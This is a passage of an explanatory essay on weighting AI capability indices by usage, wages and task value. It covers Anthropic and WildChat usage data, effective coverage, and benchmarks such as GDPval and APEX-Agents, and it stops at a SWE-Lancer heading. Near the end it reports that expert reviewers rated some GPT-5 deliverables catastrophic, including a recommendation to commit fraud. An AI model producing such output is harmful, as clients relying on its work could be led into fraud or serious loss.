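OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method, but according to Somerstep and colleagues, OpenAI matched conversations to O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities instead of its individual tasks. The most common broad activities included thinking creatively, documenting information, making decisions and solving problems, and working with computers. A model presumably makes fewer sorting errors with fewer categories, but the results are harder to turn into weights. For example, "thinking creatively" could cover both writing an advertising slogan and designing a database, and AI systems may be improving at those at very different speeds.

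Outsiders can't check either company's figures because the conversations are private. Somerstep and colleagues therefore built an index from WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from people given free access to ChatGPT. They began with about 3.2 million exchanges and kept the 1.67 million unique ones in English. A language model judged 789,768 of these, or 47.2 per cent, to be relevant to somebody's work. That share is close to OpenAI's figure for June 2024 and to the 46 per cent that Anthropic found on Claude.ai.

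A model summarised the request in each work-related chat. Somerstep and colleagues converted the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and found the three O\*NET tasks with the closest embeddings. Another model then kept only the tasks that shared a core skill or activity with the request. About 15 per cent of the work-related chats were left with no task, and most of the rest kept all three.

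The two companies' users and the WildChat users seem to spend about half their time on work, but on different kinds of work. Somerstep and colleagues give the largest weight to the arts, while Anthropic's first study gave it to computing. They also find less educational use than Anthropic and more use in protective services. The unlikely protective services result comes from translation requests, because O\*NET lists translation tasks under those occupations. Both studies find little use in legal services. Somerstep and colleagues find AI use on at least three-quarters of tasks in only 0.4 per cent of occupations, compared with Anthropic's estimate of about 4 per cent, but they had fewer conversations and had to adjust the threshold for counting a task.

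These differences may come from the people, the models or the matching. The WildChat conversations involve older ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini. The matching is also rough. Somerstep and colleagues compared distances between embeddings with distances in O\*NET's own hierarchy, and found a correlation of only 0.25 for their method and 0.20 for the embedding model that Anthropic had used.

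The choice between company data and public datasets involves a more basic trade-off. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses by AI companies often answer the company's questions rather than outside researchers', and that public datasets lean towards casual use. Anthropic has tried a compromise in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude usage and Anthropic collected the data, though this still leaves the researchers dependent on the company for their results.

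Even with perfect classification, one company's data would describe only its own customers. Suppose coding accounts for 35 per cent of conversations on one service and 10 per cent on another with four times as many conversations. Coding's combined weight is (0.35 + 4 × 0.10) / 5 = 15 per cent. Calculating weights for the whole market would require comparable categories and total volumes from every large provider.

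### Users, conversations, tokens or money

Most of the shares so far are based on the number of conversations. They could also be based on tokens, money or users. Counting users keeps people from having more influence because they talk to the assistant more often. The table applies all four measures to the three skills from the first section, using invented figures.

| Skill | Gain (doublings a year) | Users | Conversations | Tokens | Money |
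|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 | 15% | 35% | 65% | 79% |
| Document work | 1 | 65% | 55% | 34% | 20% |
| Dealing with people | 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| **Index** | | **1.2** | **1.7** | **2.3** | **2.6** |

Each user in the example has one main purpose. Coders hold 14 conversations a week, document users 5, and users who want help with people 3, which gives the conversation weights in the earlier example. A coding conversation uses three times as many tokens as one about documents, and a conversation about people uses a fifth as many. Coders also choose a model that costs twice as much per token. For the same population and models, measured capability then doubles every ten months when weighted by users and in less than five months when weighted by spending.

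The token ratios in the example are close to those Anthropic found in June. Conversations that built apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. Token use also rises with pay. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors ($80 an hour against $37), and conversations matched to their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Conversations in the best-paid third of the data used 2.07 times as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third. Users in the best-paid third took 1.53 times as many turns, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn, which together account for nearly all of the difference.

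This gives token weights some economic meaning, since more computing goes to work that employers value more. But the relationship is noisy. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, while conversations about their tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. Weighting each conversation by wage instead of tokens would change the balance between these two occupations by a factor of more than 50. A plausible reason is that pharmacists' questions are short and statistical assistants' tasks involve a lot of data, though Anthropic doesn't explain this case. About 44 per cent of the overall relationship between tokens and wages comes from the kinds of output requested, because people in better-paid work ask for more output that takes a lot of computing.

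Weighting by users' jobs instead of the tasks in their sessions also changes how much each occupation counts. The June report includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, linked to samples of their sessions. Managers were 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks were only 4 per cent of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than management. If a manager asks for help with a spreadsheet formula, weighting by task adds to another occupation's weight, while weighting by user adds to management's. Tasks are the better basis for weighting skills, though users' jobs would be more useful for finding out which workers benefit.

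Anthropic notes that its earlier work on Claude.ai found little difference between sampling conversations at random and sampling them evenly across users. The gap between the first two columns of the table may therefore be smaller in practice, at least for chat. It is probably larger for agents, where a single user can start many sessions.

Two recent studies of scientists show how hard such comparisons are. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. Weighting each scientist equally, they found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), published a day earlier, counted 207,000 research sessions and found that slightly more were for data analysis than for writing. The difference might come from the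 unit counted, the services or their users, and neither set of figures allows one to separate these explanations.

Even message counts become a poorer measure of usage when agents do more of the work. In June, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. An index that counts messages would give writing a post in chat 13 times the weight of having an agent write it. An index could count hours of work instead, but weights by agent hours would favour whatever people leave running for a long time, including work that nobody reads. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. They estimate that even non-technical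 staff would need half the working week to read all their agents' output.

Weighting by what customers pay avoids some of these problems. But many people pay a fixed subscription, so the revenue from them doesn't depend on how much they use the model or what for. List prices are easier to apply to individual tasks, but they can give very different results. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, describes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic valued its own use of Claude at the prices it charges customers. Internal use measured this way grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Including it in a money-weighted index would quickly give the developer's own priorities more weight, even though no customer had paid for that use.

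### From usage to job coverage

Usage shares add up to one across all tasks, so they don't show how much of any particular job AI is doing. A simple alternative is to count the tasks in each occupation that appear in the usage data. Across all of Anthropic's samples up to November 2025, 49 per cent of jobs had AI use on at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36 per cent in its first study. But a task can appear in the data even if Claude usually fails at it, or if it takes only minutes of the worker's week.

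The January report therefore introduced effective AI coverage, which estimates how much of a worker's day Claude can complete successfully:

coverage = Σ hᵢ pᵢ ÷ Σ hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the time a worker spends on task i, counting both how long the task takes and how often it comes up, and pᵢ is the share of conversations about the task that succeed. A task that doesn't appear in the data has a success rate of zero. The frequencies come from O\*NET, and the durations come from Anthropic's earlier productivity study. The lack of data on hours makes it hard to divide an occupation's pay among its tasks, so this method uses Claude's estimates instead of measurements.

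In the previous section's invented example, paralegals spend 26 hours of a 40-hour week on documents, 4 with people and 10 on practical support. If people use Claude for all five document tasks, with a success rate of 66 per cent, and for none of the other nine tasks, simple task coverage is 5/14, or 36 per cent. Effective coverage is higher, at 26 × 0.66 / 40, or 43 per cent, because the document tasks take up most of the week.

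In the real data, only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appear, but one of them, reading and entering data from documents, takes most of their time and usually succeeds, so they have one of the highest effective coverage figures. Radiologists also move up, because interpreting images and writing reports take up so much of their day. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks but not the laboratory work that takes the most time, so their effective coverage is lower than the count of tasks suggests.

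The success rates, 67 per cent overall on Claude.ai and 49 per cent on the API, come from Claude's own judgment of the transcripts. If Claude overrated its own work, the coverage figure for every occupation would be too high. Anthropic also warns that a conversation matched to a task may not replace any of the work. For example, a conversation matched to a teacher's lecture may not shorten the lecture.

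*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, March 2026) introduced a related measure called observed exposure. The measure combines theoretical exposure, of the kind Eloundou and colleagues estimated, with evidence that people use Claude for the tasks. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026), it gives more weight to work-related use and to automated use, in which Claude does the task with little human input. An occupation where people hand whole tasks to Claude therefore scores higher than one where they only discuss the same tasks with it.

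Observed exposure can be much lower than theoretical exposure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*, language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of computer and mathematical tasks, but observed use covers only 33 per cent. Multiplying pay by observed instead of theoretical exposure would cut the amount of exposed computing work by about two-thirds. Computing's weight in the index might still rise, because the weights have to add up to one and people use Claude even less for most other work.

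In Anthropic's June survey, respondents chose from five bands to indicate how much of their job AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. Anthropic notes that the survey mostly reaches people who use AI more than their colleagues do, and that not everyone does every task in an occupation's O\*NET list. So observed exposure probably misses some of these workers' AI use, though their answers may not be typical of their occupation.

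### The case for usage weights

Usage weights are useful to somebody choosing between two models, who mostly wants to know how much better the new one is at what they already do. An index weighted by their own usage measures that. For a company with a million customers, the average across those customers' tasks is more relevant than the average across the US labour market, which includes a lot of physical work that chatbots can't do.

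People also put time and often money into using AI. If they repeatedly bring a task to an assistant, that is some evidence that it helps, and this evidence is harder to fake than a survey answer. Users seem to take cost into account too. In Anthropic's March report, the share of conversations using Opus, then its most capable and expensive class of model, rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai for every extra $10 in the hourly wage for the task. On the API, where customers pay by the token, it rose by 2.8 points. If people pay more for better models on more valuable work, their usage contains information about value that a list of tasks doesn't.

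An AI company can also recalculate usage shares every day, far more often than O\*NET revises its task ratings. Usage data would also show shifts within a job that wage statistics miss, such as paralegals handing their drafting to AI.

Conversation counts don't measure how much each user gained. Somebody may save three hours on a contract and three minutes on a recipe, but each counts as one conversation. Usage also reflects who has signed up and how experienced they are. People who had used Claude for at least six months were 7 percentage points more likely to be using it for work than newer users, and their conversations succeeded more often, by about 3 to 5 points depending on what Anthropic controls for. An influx of beginners could therefore reduce the weight of professional skills even if existing users didn't change their habits.

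### People use AI where it already works

The most serious problem with usage weights is that they are circular. People bring AI the tasks it does well, so those tasks get more weight. Skills that AI is bad at get little weight even if the work is important, and skills it is about to master get almost none.

Research work can show this, because how researchers spend their time gives a separate set of weights for the same activities. Anthropic's November study of scientists classified sessions from August and September 2026. The figures below cover Claude chat and Cowork and come from *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The last column divides usage by time.

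| Research activity | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude sessions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 1.2 |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% | 2.0 |
| Data collection | 28.6% | 11.5% | 0.4 |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 0.6 |

Weighting by usage gives writing twice the weight that its share of working time would, and data collection less than half. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that in a survey accompanying the study, scientists rated having ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than the usage figures suggest. The low weight for data collection therefore doesn't mean that scientists think it matters less.

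Researchers use Claude more for tasks that AI can do well. A Korean summary of the same study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), explains that a language model scored each research task for how well AI could theoretically perform it. The highest-scoring fifth of tasks had a share of Claude use two to four times as large as their share of research time. The lowest fifth, which included most of the physical tasks, had almost no Claude use. Because a model assigned the scores, they could partly reflect what people already use AI for. That probably explains little of the pattern, though, since Claude clearly can't do physical tasks such as running a centrifuge.

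Users' choice of tasks also affects measured success. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its figure for Sonnet 4.5 was about 2 hours. Anthropic did a similar calculation with its usage data and got 3.5 hours on the API and about 19 hours on Claude.ai. The Claude.ai figure comes from extrapolating a straight line, and users there can correct the model as it works. Another difference is that METR gives every model the same tasks, while users bring Claude tasks they expect it to handle. Anthropic adds that a better model might not raise the success rate, because users may give it harder versions of the same task.

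Circularity can bias an index in either direction. People use AI more for skills it is already good at, while an index of progress measures how fast each skill is improving. If the skills AI is best at are also improving fastest, as is probably true of coding, usage weights will overstate the average pace of progress, but they will understate that pace if AI is best at skills with little room left to improve.

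A new skill causes the clearest error. Suppose nobody uses AI to file expenses at the start of the year because it fails too often. It then improves by 4 doublings and takes 20 per cent of use by the end of the year, while the three skills in the table share the other 80 per cent in their old proportions. With weights from the start of the year, the index is 1.65, the same as without the new skill. With weights from the end of the year, it is 0.8 × 1.65 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.12. Price statisticians often average the weights from two periods, which here gives about 1.89. This is a reasonable compromise for measuring past progress, but it can't show at the start of the year which skills will matter by the end.

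AI use seems to spread slowly to new tasks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 between its November and February samples, but almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier ones, and the share of jobs with AI use on at least a quarter of their tasks stayed close to 49 per cent. The new model may not have made much new work possible, or people may take longer than three months to discover what a model can do. O\*NET tasks are also broad enough that a model could become much more useful for one of them without any new task appearing in the sample.

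Somerstep and colleagues found a gap between capability and use by testing a model directly. They had Kimi K2.5 carry out almost 5,000 workplace scenarios based on O\*NET tasks in nine occupations, and it completed a larger share of them than the usage data would suggest. But Kimi K2.5 also wrote the scenarios and simulated the software tools, so this is weak evidence of how much more work AI could take over. It made only about 60 per cent of the required tool calls correctly, which may be one reason people don't use AI for more of this work.

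Users' choice of assistant adds another selection effect. Programmers who know that Claude is relatively strong in software engineering will tend to choose it, so an index based on Claude's usage data will give coding a large weight. That index will favour models that are good at coding, including Claude. A rival company whose customers mostly write essays could apply the same method to its own data and produce an index that ranks its own model ahead.

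Circularity matters less if AI improves at about the same rate everywhere, which is roughly what respondents to the June survey expect. Over the next 12 months, people in occupations where AI already does a lot, such as software engineering, expected about the same increase in the share of their work that AI could do as people in occupations where it does little, such as construction management. However, the respondents were regular Claude users who chose from five broad bands. A ten-point rise in that share may also require far more progress in one occupation than in another, so equal expected increases don't imply equal gains in the underlying skills.

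## Benchmarks built from salaried professional work

Weighting by usage favours work that people already bring to AI. A task-value benchmark can avoid this by testing models on a sample of paid work, including work nobody uses AI for yet, and comparing the results with a professional's. Its designers still have to decide which jobs to sample, what each task is worth and how to combine the results.

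The best-known attempt is OpenAI's GDPval. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, explain how they built it.

### How GDPval chooses its tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 per cent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. These range from real estate at 13.8 per cent to information at 5.4 per cent, and together make up about three-quarters of GDP. Within each sector, the team looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. GPT-4o labelled every O\*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60 per cent of its work, weighted by O\*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency.

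GDPval lists only four retail occupations, so its total is 44, not 45. It assigns each occupation to the sector that employs most of its workers, which has some odd results. General and operations managers work in almost every industry, but GDPval counts them as retail, along with private detectives.

GDPval's coverage looks fairly broad by pay but very narrow by number of occupations. Workers in its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a third of the $9.4 trillion US wage total that Chopra and colleagues use. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) points out that 44 is less than 5 per cent of the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET.

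Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. This produced 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation. Each task has a request, often reference files, and a deliverable made by the expert. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, describes a task in which the model has to prepare a price quote for a medical equipment manufacturer. The model gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, has to find the relevant WHO standards on the web, and must deliver an Excel file.

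Wan and colleagues estimate that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce. They used language models to generate their own test questions for under $1,000 and covered far more of the economy. They acknowledge that the published GDPval tasks are better, because they test tool use and web search and are closer to what workers hand in.

### Grading and the first results

Experts from the relevant occupation graded the 220 public tasks by ranking unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Most models attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task. The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes.

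Agreement between two graders judging the same work averaged 71 per cent. A win for the model scores 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0, and agreement is one minus the difference between the two graders' scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Two graders who flipped coins between win and loss would average 50 per cent, so 71 per cent allows for a lot of difference in taste. Averaging over many comparisons removes random disagreement, but not any preference that graders share, such as a liking for neat formatting.

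OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time. It did worse at grading strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading.

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model at launch, winning or tying 47.6 per cent of its comparisons with the human expert. It did especially well on layout and presentation, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. OpenAI's own models had improved roughly linearly over time. The best win-or-tie rate had reached 74 per cent by February 2026.

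The score also depends on how well somebody sets up the model. A general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors raised its win rate by about 5 percentage points.

### Equal weight for a $13 task and a $4,000 task

Total pay determines which occupations the benchmark includes, but not how much each one counts toward the headline score. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, and every task counts equally. General and operations managers earn $477 billion a year in total and concierges earn $1.8 billion, but each occupation gets 1/44 of the weight.

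In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues value each task by multiplying the hours an expert would need by the median hourly wage for the occupation. The public tasks have a mean value of $398 but a median of $175, because a few are worth far more than the rest. Their values range from $13 to $4,114. The published percentiles imply that the lowest-value half of these tasks accounts for at most 17 per cent of their total value. In the full set of 1,320 tasks, one task worth $32,029 makes up about 6 per cent of the total.

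Models win most often on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer. Longer tasks have higher prices, so weighting tasks by dollars would probably lower the headline score. This is an inference, because Patwardhan and colleagues don't report a dollar-weighted score. For example, if a model won 50 per cent of its comparisons on the cheaper half of the tasks and 30 per cent on the other half, and the cheaper half made up about 15 per cent of the total dollar value, its score would be 40 per cent with equal weights and about 33 per cent with dollar weights.

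The inference could fail if models did much better in highly paid occupations, because prices also depend on hourly wages. A dollar-weighted score would be less reliable, since it would depend heavily on a few long tasks. That unreliability is a fair reason to report the equal-weighted figure, as long as readers don't take it as the share of the work's value that AI can produce.

### What a win is worth after review

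Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate how much money a model could save. They assume that an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is

M + R + (1 − w) H

where M is the cost of running the model, R is the cost of the expert's time reviewing the output, w is the model's win rate and H is the cost of an expert doing the task unaided. On the public tasks, H averages $361 and R averages $86. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, and its win rate was 39 per cent, defined here as the share of its deliverables that graders rated better than the expert's. So the expected cost is

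0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 ≈ $307.

Using GPT-5 reduces the cost from $361 to $307, a saving of 15 per cent, or a ratio of about 1.18. The time saving is smaller, with a ratio of 1.12. If the expert accepted everything without review, the cost ratio would be 474. The headline claim that AI does professional work hundreds of times more cheaply therefore holds only if nobody checks or fixes the work.

By this formula, trying a model saves money only if w H is greater than M + R, which for these averages means a win rate above 24 per cent. GPT-4o, at 12.5 per cent, made the work more expensive. For GPT-5, retrying after each failure raises the saving to as much as 1.63 times, if every attempt has the same chance of success.

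The paper has two averages for the value of the same 220 tasks, $361 here and $398 in its summary statistics, with no explanation for the difference. Using $398 would raise the saving only slightly, to 1.21 times.

A bigger problem is that the calculation multiplies the average win rate by the average cost of a task. If models lose more often on expensive tasks, this underestimates the cost of having experts redo the failed work. Suppose half the tasks cost $100 and half cost $622, so that the mean is still $361, and the model wins 49 per cent of the cheap ones and 29 per cent of the expensive ones. Its average win rate is still 39 per cent, but the average cost of redoing the failures rises from $220 to $246 and the saving falls to 1.08 times. These numbers are invented, but GDPval's results on task length suggest that the true error is in the same direction.

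Other omissions make the model look worse than it is. Experts would probably learn to review its work faster and to write better prompts after a failed attempt. The formula also assumes that an expert's own work needs no review, which is rarely true in a law firm or a hospital.

### Re-weighting GDPval by sector output

Other researchers can combine the published tasks differently. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley did this in *Joules-to-GDP* (October 2026), which measures how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. They ran the 220 tasks on five models that anyone can download. If a model's deliverable beats or ties the expert's, they credit the model with the task's full value, which is the expert's hours multiplied by the median wage. If it loses, they credit it with nothing.

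Zeinali and colleagues consider equal weights an accident of how OpenAI sampled the tasks. They first give each of the nine sectors its share of the sectors' combined GDP, then divide that share among the sector's occupations in proportion to employment:

weight of occupation = sector's share of GDP × occupation's share of the sector's workers

The second factor counts only workers in the occupations that GDPval covers. For example, professional services accounts for about 10.7 per cent of the nine sectors' GDP, and software developers make up about 30 per cent of the workers in its five covered occupations, so they get a weight of 3.2 per cent.

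They decided against weighting by the wage bill because wages already determine the value of each task, so the weights would count pay a second time. An occupation that paid twice as much per hour would then count four times as much per worker for tasks of the same length. This argument applies to the total dollar value they want to measure, but not to a win rate, which contains no wages. Wage-bill weights would therefore be a sensible way to bring pay into GDPval's headline score.

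How much each occupation counts depends heavily on the choice of weights. The last column of the table shows the total pay that Patwardhan and colleagues list for each group, divided by $3 trillion.

| Occupations | Equal weights | Sector GDP and employment | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 2.3% | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Nurses, nurse practitioners and pharmacists | 6.8% | 6.1% | 13.7% |
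| Lawyers | 2.3% | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Child, family and school social workers | 2.3% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Concierges and recreation workers | 4.5% | 3.9% | 0.4% |

Concierges and recreation workers get more weight than software developers under sector GDP weights, although developers earn about 18 times as much in total. This is because real estate and government are large sectors whose digital occupations employ relatively few people. Much of real estate's output is rent, including the rent that statisticians impute to homeowners, and rent has little to do with how much work anyone does. Real estate gets about 18 per cent of the weight, while its five occupations earn about 2 per cent of the total pay.

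These differences barely affect the average win-or-tie rate of the strongest model in the study, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Applying each of the three sets of weights to the results that Zeinali and colleagues report by occupation gives about 58 per cent. Weighting by total pay gives extra weight to registered nurses, where GLM 5.2 matched the expert on only one task in five, but also to software developers and general managers, where it matched the expert on four in five, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

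The result covers one model and only five tasks per occupation, so a single different judgment would move an occupation's rate by 20 percentage points. The grader was a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. The result shows that weighting can make little difference to a model's measured performance at one time, but it does not measure how fast models improve.

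Zeinali and colleagues also compared GLM 5.2 with experts who used Claude. These experts took about 23 per cent less time under the paper's weights, and GLM 5.2 matched their work only about half as often as it matched the work of unaided experts. With this comparison, the model's net value per unit of energy fell by 70 per cent. GDPval's standard comparison assumes that professionals don't use AI, which will be true of fewer workplaces as adoption spreads.

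### APEX and the market for expert data

The company Mercor has built benchmarks from a much narrower range of jobs. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) tests models on investment banking, management consulting, corporate law and primary care medicine. An extended version has 100 unpublished cases per job. GPT-5 had the highest score when that version was released, at 67 per cent.

Mercor has a commercial interest in the results. It recruits professionals through its talent marketplace and sells data they write. Its *APEX Benchmarks* page, which ranks the models, also advertises more than 50,000 expert-written tasks for companies to train on. A benchmark on which models fall short of professionals is good advertising for that data. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a reason to prefer results that outsiders can check.

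Mercor published all the tasks and marking criteria for the follow-up, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), so outsiders can check it. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent 5 to 10 days on simulated projects, sending each other emails and making spreadsheets and slides. This produced 33 sets of project files, averaging 166 files each. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that a model has to complete using those files and ordinary office software.

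APEX-Agents has 160 tasks for each of its three professions, so corporate lawyers have a third of the weight. In GDPval, all lawyers together have about 2 per cent. Management consultants, who have another third of the weight in APEX-Agents, don't appear in GDPval. Neither benchmark is presented as matching the economy's proportions, but their names include "productivity" or "GDP", so readers could easily assume that they do.

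The tasks cover only part of these jobs. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 professionals and found that core activities took up 47 per cent of their time. The rest was meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time.

To pass a task, a model must meet every criterion set for it, about four on average. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score at launch, at 24.0 per cent, and GPT-5.2 was statistically tied with it at 23.0 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge, but in a test its marking matched that of human experts on 98.5 per cent of criteria. Scores depend heavily on how repeated attempts are counted. GPT-5.2 passed 40 per cent of tasks at least once in eight attempts, while no model passed more than 13.4 per cent on all eight. The first figure matters more when someone can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one, and the second matters more when nobody can.

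Scores on APEX-Agents have risen quickly, and Mercor's leaderboard now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2 per cent. Mercor also runs an extended version of GDPval with 132 new tasks of its own. The leading models score about 10 to 18 points lower on it than on the public tasks. The gap may exist because models trained on the public tasks, or because Mercor's tasks are harder. Mercor sells new tasks, so it benefits if people believe the first explanation.

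Vidgen and colleagues also checked experts' time estimates by having professionals who hadn't written the tasks do 96 of them from scratch. These professionals took 1.37 hours on average, while the estimates averaged 1.70 hours, about 24 per cent too high. The paper gives the error as 33 per cent, which doesn't match its own averages. GDPval's hours for unaided work are also experts' own estimates, though other experts reviewed them. The time experts spent reviewing models' work, by contrast, was recorded by software. If GDPval's estimates were too high by the same proportion, the true cost of unaided work would be $291 per task instead of $361, and GPT-5's saving would fall from 1.18 to 1.10 times.

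### Agents' Last Exam

A benchmark can also use professional work without using money. In *Agents' Last Exam*, a project led from the University of California, Berkeley, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) grouped O\*NET occupations by the kind of software they use. They left out sectors whose main work isn't digital, which left 55 subfields. They say they didn't choose industries by economic rank.

More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already finished, many of which had taken days or weeks. Outside submissions supplied 960 of the benchmark's 1,490 tasks, and the organisers commissioned the other 530. A subfield's weight therefore depends partly on how many of its experts sent in usable projects. The organisers made only 150 tasks public, to stop developers from training on the rest.

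Grading relies on automatic checks against a reference file or a fixed list of criteria. This is cheaper and more consistent than GDPval's human comparisons, but it limits the kind of work the benchmark can include. Sun and colleagues would reject a task that asked for an original role-playing game, but they accept one that asks for an exact copy of an existing game, because a program can compare the two. Wang and colleagues found the same bias towards easily checked work in benchmarks for AI agents, and choosing tasks from real projects doesn't remove it.

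When the benchmark was released in June 2026, the best system tested was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, which scored below 50 per cent on the easiest tier and below 10 per cent on the hardest, where the average pass rate across systems was under 1 per cent. The same system scored 82 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a research benchmark of command-line work. Sun and colleagues argue that better tests of this kind would help close the gap between benchmark scores and effects on GDP. Their score can't measure that gap, though, because it doesn't assign tasks a monetary value.

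Very few benchmarks report a dollar figure. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) lists "economic value" as one of the scores for OneMillion-Bench. It lists win rates for GDPval, and pass rates and average scores for APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam. Most benchmarks described as measuring economic value use it to select tasks and then count successes.

### What self-contained tasks leave out

Every GDPval request contains all the information the model needs. In an office, much of the work is finding out what the client wants, which version of a file is current, and who has to approve the result. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out context by shortening the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the answer. GPT-5 performed worse and had trouble working out the missing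 context. The test used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its scores aren't comparable with the main results.

Experts who graded GDPval rated 89 per cent of the prompts as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear as they would expect at work. Some professional requests are complete, especially when one expert writes to another. But the experts were judging instructions for tasks that somebody had already defined, and a lot of paid work goes into defining tasks.

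Brand and Burnham consider GDPval's materials less realistic than those in APEX-Agents, which include irrelevant files and half-finished projects, so a model has to find what it needs. They also point out that in both benchmarks a model receives one request and makes one delivery, with no chance to ask a question or respond to feedback. The same is true of the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, which they review too.

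GDPval also excludes work that depends on talking to other people, unwritten knowledge, private personal data or a company's own software. In the invented three-skill example from the first section, it would put almost all its weight on document work and coding and almost none on dealing with people. Wan and colleagues used a language model to simulate workers doing their jobs. They found that private data and proprietary systems were the main barriers to further time savings, apart from limits inherent in chatbots, such as being unable to do physical work. GDPval therefore leaves out some of the conditions most likely to stop AI from being useful, and a high score is weak evidence that a company can overcome them.

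More than half of GDPval's tasks involve web research, which makes them less stable over time. Brand and Burnham found that two of the public tasks already relied on dead links. About 5 per cent were set at a time that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier now that the figures are available.

A win rate doesn't distinguish rare but serious mistakes from minor shortcomings, because a slightly weaker report and a dangerous error both count as one loss. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. Their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but not as good as the original expert's. In about 29 per cent of the ratings, they rated the work bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3 per cent where they rated it catastrophic, for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation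 to commit fraud. In another 23 per cent, the new expert thought the model's work was better.

Those 3 per cent of failures can easily cancel out the savings. GPT-5 failed to beat the expert on 61 per cent of deliverables, so up to about 1.8 per cent of all its work was catastrophic. The formula gives a saving of about $54 per task. If reviewers caught none of the catastrophic errors, the saving would disappear once the average error cost about $3,000. If they caught nine out of ten, the threshold would be about $30,000. An error in a concierge's restaurant list is very unlikely to cost that much, but one at a hospital or an investment bank could easily cost more. The paper acknowledges that its cost analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic errors.

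Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with how useful AI is, but they don't think a perfect score would mean full automation of the jobs. They compare it to the effect of coding agents on programmers, who now spend less time writing code and more time planning, delegating and checking. GDPval's figures give some idea of how far this shift could go. If a model's win rate were 100 per cent and experts still reviewed everything at today's cost, each task would cost $87 instead of $361, and nearly all of the $87 would pay for experts' review time.

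## Benchmarks priced by what clients paid

GDPval estimates a task's price by multiplying an expert's hours by a typical wage. A benchmark built from finished freelance jobs can instead use what clients actually paid. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, helped build a benchmark of freelance projects partly because each project is self-contained and has a clear brief, price and deliverable.

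### SWE-Lancer

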